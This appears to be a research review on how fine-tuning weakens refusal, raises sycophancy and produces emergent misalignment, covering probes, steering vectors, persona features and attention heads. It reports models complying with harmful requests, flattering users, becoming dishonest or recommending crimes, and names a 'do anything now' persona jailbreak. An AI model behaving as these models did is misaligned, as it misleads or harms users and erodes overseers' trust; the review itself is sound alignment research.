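It is unclear why instruction data weakens refusal more. Its prompts may resemble harmful requests in form. "Provide instructions on how to rob a bank" is phrased like an Alpaca prompt, so a model that has learned to begin answering Alpaca prompts at once may also begin answering this request, whereas GSM8K teaches it to begin answering word problems. But GSM8K also weakened refusal in all three runs on OLMo-2-13B. Fraser and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, which found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical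 formats did the most damage.

Another possibility is that training on new kinds of answers causes the damage. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The training procedure was also the same, so the second version is a good matched control. Training on the model's own answers raised harmful compliance far less, and one pass through Dolly with these answers even lowered it. This suggests that fine-tuning does little harm when the answers are close to what the model would have written anyway. However, the paper describes the model as instruction-tuned but links to the version that Meta released as a base model. If the researchers used the base model, the experiment may not be much evidence about refusals learned in post-training.

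### What changes inside the model

As with jailbreaks, a model that refuses less may no longer recognize harmful requests, or it may recognize them and answer anyway. If the cause is forgetting, we would expect the model to no longer recognize them. To test which happens, Cao and colleagues examined the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues had found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

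They trained linear probes at both positions in every layer of each original model to separate 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. They then froze the probes and tested them on the retrained models with 288 new requests of each kind. A frozen probe succeeds only if the model still represents harm as it did before, whereas a newly trained probe could also succeed if the information had moved.

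For each probe, they measured the separation

d′ = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ,

where each μ is the average score of one group of requests and σ is the spread of scores within the groups. Retention is d′ in the retrained model divided by d′ in the original, so 1 means that nothing was lost. The table gives median retention in the later layers, along with a control probe discussed below.

| What the frozen probe detects | Position | Models with weakened refusal | Models that kept refusing |
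|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | End of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness | End of template | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Length of the request | End of request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length of the request | End of template | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the harmfulness probe worked almost perfectly in all 138 models, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, just before the answer, the signal was weaker. The representations of harmful requests had moved toward those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. In the models with weakened refusal, the gap between the two averages fell to 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the median retention of 0.38.

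The bank request shows the same change. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, it scored 1.02 at the end of the template in the original Llama model. The score fell to 0.52 after training on Alpaca but was 1.01 after training on GSM8K.

Models that lost more of the signal strongly tended to lose more of their refusal behavior. Across the 138 models, the Spearman correlation between retention at the end of the template and the rise in harmful compliance was −0.87. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that models with a larger rise always had lower retention.) The exceptions among the datasets also followed this pattern. When GSM8K weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B, retention fell to between 0.20 and 0.23, the lowest of any LoRA run.

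Some loss at this token is unsurprising, because answers start there and fine-tuning trains the model on new ones. To account for this, Cao and colleagues included the control, a probe for whether a request is longer than is typical for its group. Request length has nothing to do with harm, yet its signal also shrank in every retrained model, and somewhat more where refusal had weakened. So fine-tuning affects more than the harmfulness signal at this token. But the harmfulness signal shrank less than the length signal in models that kept refusing, and much more in models whose refusal had weakened.

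These results count against forgetting as the main cause, although the evidence is weaker than the first row of the table suggests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. On requests from other sources, median retention in the models with weakened refusal was still higher at the end of the request (0.84) than at the end of the template (0.46), but these models do seem to lose a little of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

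In the same experiment, median retention along the refusal direction after fine-tuning was 0.43 where refusal had weakened and 0.88 where it had not. The activations therefore moved along that direction when refusal fell, as the concentration claim requires.

Cao and colleagues don't claim that this movement caused the fall. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template largely reflect what the model is about to do. In the original models, the probe there flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of them. A model that is about to comply would probably score lower at the end of the template whatever had weakened its refusal. To test whether the movement caused the fall, researchers would have to restore the old refusal coordinate in the retrained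 models.

The original model's probe scores barely predicted which harmful requests the retrained model would answer (AUROC 0.45 to 0.68, depending on the model). The retrained model's own scores predicted this much better (0.70 to 0.96). If fine-tuning weakened all refusals equally, the model would first start answering the requests it had been closest to answering before, and the original scores should have predicted which ones those were. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken some refusals much more than others, although the probe's score is only a rough guide to how firmly a model refuses.

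### How early refusal changes

Cao and colleagues also saved checkpoints from 40 of the LoRA runs after 25, 50 and 100 steps. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the end of the template had fallen to 0.50 after 25 steps (200 examples) and finished at 0.45. Harmful compliance rose more slowly: it was up 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 by the end.

The internal signal had therefore completed about 90% of its fall when compliance had completed about 40% of its rise. This lag fits the threshold expected for firm refusals. In seven of the eight models, retention after 25 steps was already lower in every run that ended with weakened refusal than in any run that did not.

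Refusal changed after only two hundred everyday examples, so it is clearly quick to change under this kind of training, but this doesn't show that it changes first. The learning rate was near its peak during those first steps, so other habits may have changed just as quickly. Cao and colleagues did not measure answer length, hedging or sycophancy at the same checkpoints. Measuring answer length with a program would have been easy, and it would have been the first real test under ordinary fine-tuning of whether refusal changes before other behaviors.

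### Chance and the training objective

Whether a study finds a side effect can depend on the random seed. When Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, harmful compliance rose from 1.4% to 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8%, depending only on the seed. The highest and lowest of three seeds typically differed by 5 percentage points. Each model answered the same requests, always using the most probable next token, so these differences arose in training.

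Randomness in the answers adds to this. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model per dataset and sampled their answers, as is normal for chat models. The copies varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, where they fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. Repeated tests of a single copy also gave different results. Such differences could easily reorder a ranking of which behaviors changed most, so a study with one run per condition gives little evidence about small differences between behaviors.

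The training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve, may also matter. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and other chat models on the same subject matter with six objectives. Three were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that favors a preferred answer over a rejected one. A fourth, KL-regularized fine-tuning, penalizes departures from the model's original probabilities. A fifth, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to misbehave to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will associate misbehavior with such instructions.

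One test of the models used a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character who can "do anything now". After training on up to 50,000 tokens of GSM8K, Llama was about equally vulnerable under all six training objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the attack succeeded most often after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and least often after ORPO.

The broader averages are less impressive. Across five jailbreaks and all amounts of GSM8K training, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO, 8.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% after KL-regularized fine-tuning, which the paper recommends for robustness. On the other three datasets, all six objectives averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. The evidence that the objective matters is fairly good for ORPO on mathematics but weak elsewhere. ORPO also had an advantage over plain supervised fine-tuning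 because it trained on pairs that contrasted safe answers with unsafe ones. DPO used such pairs too and showed no clear benefit, so the pairs alone can't explain ORPO's better result.

Training on mathematics may not always be harmless. Long supervised training on GSM8K made the Llama model easier to jailbreak here, although the same model kept refusing plain requests after GSM8K training in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. Plain requests may be too easy a test. However, the harmfulness signal at the end of the template stayed almost intact in the Llama runs on GSM8K (retention of 0.94 to 1.02), so there was little sign of a hidden weakening with that amount of training.

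Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how readily the models endorsed narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic statements. Endorsement rose clearly only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting. It did not rise significantly at any dose under ORPO or KL-regularized fine-tuning. Resistance to jailbreaks seems to have changed at a smaller dose than these personality measures, as the priority claim predicts. But the two tests differ in scale and noise, so a more precise personality test might have detected a change at a smaller dose.

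Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable. The paper also treats its truthfulness benchmark, TruthfulQA, as a measure of sycophancy. But TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, not whether they agree with an opinion the user has stated, so stable scores on it are poor evidence about sycophancy.

### Training for warmth

The best evidence on sycophancy comes from a study that changed only the tone of the training answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations between people and chatbots and had each answer rewritten to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o, on the results.

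The warm models made more mistakes on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, with or without a false belief.

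Most of the increase in errors therefore appeared even when there was no opinion to agree with. Sycophancy in the narrow sense accounts for only about 4 additional points. General damage is unlikely to explain this increase in agreement, because scores for broad knowledge and school mathematics barely changed except in the smallest model.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a matched control, training two of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So fine-tuning in itself did not cause the higher error rates. A system prompt asking for warmth had similar but smaller and less consistent effects, which suggests that the side effect comes more from the tone than from the training method.

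The warm models declined harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, about as often as the originals did. By contrast, fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Both studies used LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Cao and colleagues took most of their harmful requests from AdvBench. Warmth training used more than twice as many message pairs as the Alpaca fine-tuning and made two passes through them.

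The comparison is evidence against the generality claim, since which side effects appeared depended on the training data. It also fits the idea that training a model on answers like its own does less damage. The warm answers were originally real chatbot replies, so apart from their tone they may have been close to what the models would have written. However, the two studies differ in other training details, and Cao and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so we don't know whether training on Alpaca would have changed it.

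The warm models also gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals. Longer answers had slightly fewer errors, but warmth still raised the error rate by 7 points after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length. Nobody has measured whether the warm models also hedged less. If they dropped qualifications to please sad users, that would be evidence for the claim.

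### Does less sycophancy mean more refusal?

If sycophancy and refusal depend on the same eagerness to please, reducing sycophancy should also make a model refuse more. In September 2026, Wang, Zou and Wu tested this in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* on three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They used the base models, so the results may not carry over to finished chat models.

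For each model, the researchers compared sycophantic and independent answers to the same 1,400 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature whose activity differed most. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 Alpaca examples while adding that feature's direction to its activations. The added direction already pushes the model toward sycophantic answers, so training needs to change the weights less. Once training ends and the researchers stop adding the direction, the model should be less sycophantic than one trained without it. Subtracting the direction during training should have the opposite effect.

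Both predictions held at moderate strengths. In the 35-billion-parameter model, adding the vector lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while refusal of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusal fell by 7.1. Subtracting the vector made all three models more sycophantic but barely changed refusal. Where refusal improved, random directions from the autoencoder sometimes improved it as much. Sycophancy changed far more than plain refusal did, which is among the clearest signs that the two behaviors can vary separately.

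The result was different when Wang and colleagues added to each harmful request a sentence that invoked praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to pressure the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sycophantic mixture lowered refusal of these requests by 8, 25 and 28 points in the three models, from smallest to largest. Adding the vector during training brought refusal back up by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points.

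So sycophancy and refusal interact when pleasing the user is part of the request. The recovery is less certain than the loss, because Wang and colleagues selected which trained models to report and describe some training recipes as exploratory. The added sentences also combined flattery with an instruction to comply, so a model that had become less obedient but no less eager to please would also have improved.

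The experiment also provides some evidence that models can learn to refuse before post-training. The reported gains imply that the two larger base models refused about nine in ten of the harmful requests under pressure before any of this fine-tuning. As with earlier Qwen models, the most likely reason is that the pretraining data included text written by chat models.

### Two cases from deployed models

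Companies sometimes discover side effects only after releasing a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

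The increase in sycophancy was an unintended side effect, but it was closer to the training target than Alpaca's effect on refusal, since rewarding answers that users like comes close to rewarding agreement. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and did not report training runs that removed one change at a time. The episode also cannot show that sycophancy changed before other behaviors or more than they did, because OpenAI's release process had no test for it. Results from its other behavior tests generally looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to positive ratings from trial users.

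In the other case, reported in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. The data looked like ordinary post-training material. Anthropic left that training out of the next version, Opus 4.8, released in May 2026.

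Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flawed code unreported. Anthropic's launch announcement puts the difference at a factor of about four. But the new model did worse in a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine company for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 or $5,787, depending on its effort setting, while Opus 4.7 had finished with $10,937 or $7,971.

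This is what we would expect if the dataset had taught both commercial skill and dishonesty. But the two versions differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one dataset. Dishonesty is also not one of the four suspected behaviors, although it may be connected to hedging. Anthropic notes that people who tried early versions of Opus 4.8 complained of excessive hedging and a colder tone. Training a model to admit what it doesn't know may also make it hedge more than intended, but a few informal complaints are weak evidence that the two habits change together.

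## Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. The effect on unrelated answers is unusually large, and most of it doesn't seem to be a change in refusal, sycophancy, hedging or response length. If those behaviors absorb most changes to a chat model, emergent misalignment should be a side effect of a change in one of them.

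### The original experiment and its controls

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. As Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. The second figure better indicates how broad the change was.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two altered versions of the data. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither model showed misalignment in testing, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. These controls are well matched because the data had almost the same form and size. Drift would have appeared in all three models, so this spillover depends on what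 the training answers imply about whoever wrote them.

Another comparison model had learned to accept harmful requests. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said that this model gave basically no misaligned answers to the eight questions. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests without becoming misaligned in this sense.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* disputes the name "emergent misalignment". It proposes that fine-tuning merely breaks the controls that post-training added, so the model reverts to its default behavior. The comparison model that accepted harmful requests is evidence against this, at least if the controls are refusals.

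Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, provide stronger evidence against it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in any of these areas caused misalignment, while correct advice did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

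Losing refusal training therefore can't be the main cause. But the helpful-only model had still learned to act as an assistant, so fine-tuning might weaken the assistant character. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice, the helpful-only version of another model, o3-mini, became more misaligned than the ordinary version, so safety training may offer some protection when a model learns from its own answers.

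### How far misaligned models share a direction

If a few directions carry most changes, models that became misaligned through different training data should have changed in the same way internally. To test this, Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on its misaligned and aligned answers in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Wang and colleagues, adding this vector to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

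Directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. However, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the training sets behind this result all featured people asking for advice. They repeated the comparison with other formats in two 32-billion-parameter models. In some cases they rewrote the same content as code, turning a piece of bad medical advice into a function that returned it.

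| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

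Format seems to matter as much as subject. In Olmo, ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%, so the insecure-code direction did not account for the medical model's misalignment. That direction may partly be noise, because insecure code produces fewer misaligned answers to extract it from, and the comparison doesn't include a random vector.

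*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports on a related effect, where well-behaved training data make a model misaligned. Here the directions differed even more clearly, and those from different subject areas were nearly perpendicular. Broad misbehavior therefore doesn't always involve the same direction, even though the advice datasets repeatedly produce similar ones.

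### Features that represent characters

A direction found by a difference of means has to be interpreted separately. To find out what changes during fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after bad-advice training, took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and steered with each one.

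The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text and on jailbreaks that assign a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

Several of the other influential features represented sarcasm or satire. One of the sarcasm features increased factual errors, whereas the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. None of these features alone reproduced the pattern of misbehavior in any retrained model. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern, which fits the low cosines in the table. So "the misaligned persona" appears to be a mixture of related characters that varies with the training data.

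Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn these characters from pretraining text and that fine-tuning then selects them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and retrieved stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining, but it doesn't show that removing those stories would prevent emergent misalignment.

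The same training also suppresses assistant features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features whose activity had fallen most. The one that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens an assistant message. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the retrained models while keeping incoherent answers below 1%.

However, many of the features that best restored alignment caused little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. Subtracting the assistant feature made answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which resembles the theatrical style that Lu and colleagues produced by steering away from the assistant. Leaving the assistant character seems to allow a model to adopt a bad character without ensuring that it does.

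### Why a broad change is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models trained on bad medical advice learn to be misaligned in general more easily than they learn to give bad advice only on medical questions. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that amplifying a bad character reduces the loss because it makes the training answers more probable.

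As a simple example of how this could work, suppose the score for a bad answer is 3a + bm, where a measures a shift toward a bad character, b is a change that applies only to medical questions, and m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. Training on bad medical advice raises the score on medical questions from 0 to 2. Gradient descent changes a and b in proportion to their effects on the score, so a grows three times as fast as b, and they end at a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The score on a history question is then 1.8, so 90% of the change carries over. If a and b affected the score equally, 50% would carry over. The training questions are all medical, so no training example penalizes this carryover.

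*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution. It found no strong run that fitted the training data at least as well while keeping the model better aligned on other questions. This suggests that ordinary training does not easily reach a narrow solution, though one may still exist.

The general change is still uneven across prompts. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the retrained model tended to answer more harmfully the closer a prompt was to the training data, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. Zhang and colleagues likewise predicted alignment scores on individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning, in both the original chat models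 and their base models. In the example, b seems to also affect nearby topics, while a affects everything.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a generally evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08. But that average combines −0.66 in Olmo, where the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, with +0.69 in Gemma. The evidence that instruction and fine-tuning have different effects is much weaker in some models than in others. A persona could also affect some topics more than others, so an uneven effect doesn't rule one out.

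### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Researchers usually extract a misalignment direction from a model that is already misaligned, so the direction may only reflect the effects of that training. In a July 2026 study, Nadaf instead extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it, then tested whether misalignment depends on them.

Nadaf had the model write a response under a neutral system prompt and then read it twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. From many such differences, Nadaf computed four leading directions each for medicine, finance, sports and code.

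These four directions span a subspace, the set of all their weighted sums. If the columns of U and V are four perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / 4,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical. For random subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations, it averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The persona subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, and all six pairs were between 0.479 and 0.545. Some overlap was bound to appear, because a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers defined all four.

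Subspaces built from contrasts in writing style overlapped even more between areas, with an average of 0.801. Nadaf argues that this is unsurprising, since formal and casual writing differ in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. The more relevant comparison is between what the persona subspaces share and what the style subspaces share. That overlap was only 0.182, though this is still about a hundred times the random level. The persona subspace is therefore distinct from style, but the two partly overlap.

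#### Preventing and inducing misalignment

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activations at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With the subspace removed, the model gave no misaligned answers in any of the 83 groups of test questions. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

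This result doesn't show that the subspace is what turns narrow training into broad misalignment, because the same intervention also prevented the model from learning to give bad advice in the training area. The measure of that behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned the narrow behavior, it had nothing to generalize. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. The random control is also imperfect, because the persona subspace probably carries much more of the model's normal activity than a random one does.

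Adding the subspace to the original model avoids the first problem. As the strength increased, misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. So a disposition the model could already represent is enough to produce broadly misaligned answers, although one would expect adding a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers to make a model reckless.

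Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other directions. Similarly, when Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu replaced a single coordinate, they found that most of the effect of a sycophancy instruction depended on other directions.

When Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight gradient during training, the misalignment rate was almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The weights can evidently change in other ways that still move the activations into the subspace. Editing the weights after training also failed. In one test, about 97% of the removed directions reappeared within the subspace that the edit had cleared.

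Other attempts at prevention have had mixed results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that penalizing changes in selected features prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training. Nadaf also cites a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Training may compensate for a constant push in one direction, while removing the direction adds no such push to compensate for.

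#### Curvature and the first training step

Nadaf found that the loss curved upward normally in every persona direction tested, and that the total curvature was 6.92 times that of a random subspace. This contradicts one possible explanation for the effect, that the loss is flat along these directions, which would let a model drift along them with little increase in loss.

High curvature fits the idea that training favors changes with strong effects. In the example of bad medical advice, the loss curves nine times as sharply along a as along b, and training changes a most. But Nadaf measured curvature in a different set of weight directions, built from the updates of three already misaligned models, and nobody has measured how much those directions overlap with the persona subspace. Nadaf also didn't build a matching set from harmless fine-tuning runs, so high curvature may be typical of any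 weights that fine-tuning changes.

The first-step experiment is a bigger problem for the persona account. Nadaf defined a margin M as the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones, averaged over unrelated questions. The optimizer's first update changes each weight by the same amount, in the direction u = −sign(∇L), where L is the training loss. The dot product ∇M·u predicts whether that step favors misaligned answers. The table gives it as a cosine so that steps of different sizes can be compared.

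| Source of the first step | Cosine with the gradient of the misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with requests and answers scrambled | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Training on insecure code moved the chat model slightly further than training on the same code with an educational purpose, by about 7% of the effect the two share. Harmless chat moved it further than either, so most of the early movement is unrelated to bad intent. It resembles drift, since training on any real text moves this model in the same general direction.

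The early push doesn't determine the final behavior. After longer training on harmless data from four areas, the model gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% after training on bad data from four areas. Many kinds of training can cause the same small change in log-probabilities without making misaligned answers more likely than aligned ones.

Nadaf's models also did not reproduce the original experiment's most important contrast in their answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The difference in intent appeared only in the gradients. All these results come from one 14-billion-parameter chat model, so they can't show whether the persona subspace existed before post-training or whether other models have one.

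### Attention heads in common

Models can share a direction while using different components to produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, October 2026) tested whether the components are the same in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice.

For each version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions, which would almost never happen by chance.

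They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

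The heads were clearly important for two versions and less so for the medical one. Answers did not become less coherent, so the effect isn't just damage to the model. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between versions. Outputs from another version restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to function similarly in each version.

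This supports concentration within similar training sets. All three sets consist of advice, where Li and colleagues also found high similarity, and the versions started from the same small model. A version trained on insecure code would be a much harder test. Haseeb and Tahir used only nine prompts and didn't test whether replacing the heads changed refusal or sycophancy.

### Refusal, the assistant axis or something else

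Refusal is the least likely candidate for what the common direction represents. The helpful-only GPT-4o had no refusal training to lose but still became misaligned, and the model that learned to accept harmful requests stayed aligned on the eight questions. Training on harmless instruction data can also weaken refusal substantially, yet training on correct advice did not produce broad misalignment.

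The assistant axis is a better candidate, since training on bad advice suppresses assistant features and restoring one of them can realign a model. The directions Nadaf extracted had an average cosine of 0.565 with the assistant direction, far too high for coincidence. But when Nadaf removed that overlap and repeated the prevention experiment, the misalignment rate was still 0.0%. The remaining part of the directions was therefore enough to prevent misalignment, although this test has the same weakness as the first if it also stopped the model from learning the training task.

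In OpenAI's experiments, subtracting the assistant feature did not reliably cause misalignment, which also suggests that misalignment is not simply the assistant axis reversed. Perhaps this is because distance from the assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it, as Lu and colleagues found with the angel and the demon.

The common direction is therefore best understood as a representation of reckless or malicious characters that is separate from movement away from the assistant, though the two partly overlap. It changes so much with the format of the training data that "direction" is too precise a word for it.

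These representations could still interact with refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, built a direction for a compliant persona in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. This direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, and the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the assistant axis in both. Yet adding the compliant-persona direction at layer 20 cut Llama's refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%.

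More than half of Llama's answers under this steering were degenerate, so the model did not simply become compliant. Zhong and Li restored refusals to 96.8% by removing the persona direction at layer 20, but they had added it at the same layer, so the removal mostly cancels the addition. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. A change of persona can therefore suppress refusal even when the persona and refusal directions look separate. If a misaligned persona acts in the same way, some loss of refusal would be a consequence of emergent misalignment rather than its cause.

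Sycophancy also looks like a separate disposition. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS and Qwen models on sycophantic answers. They then measured harmful compliance, truthfulness, willingness to lie, and alignment with human values in open-ended answers. Misalignment on these measures rose by less than 5 percentage points relative to the original models.

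So making a model more agreeable isn't enough to make it broadly misaligned. The training answers may have been too mild, because agreeing with someone's opinion is less obviously harmful than telling them to ignore a medical problem. A fairer comparison would train one model to endorse dangerous mistakes that users suggest and another to suggest the same mistakes unprompted. If both became equally misaligned, the harmful content would matter more than the agreement.

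### What changes first

The priority claim predicts that refusal, sycophancy or another assistant-style behavior will change before misalignment appears. The best evidence on timing is about the trained task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models through 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In five of those runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

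One would expect this order from a threshold, because misaligned answers start out very unlikely. A shift toward a bad character could begin at the first step and stay invisible until it is large enough to change what the model says.

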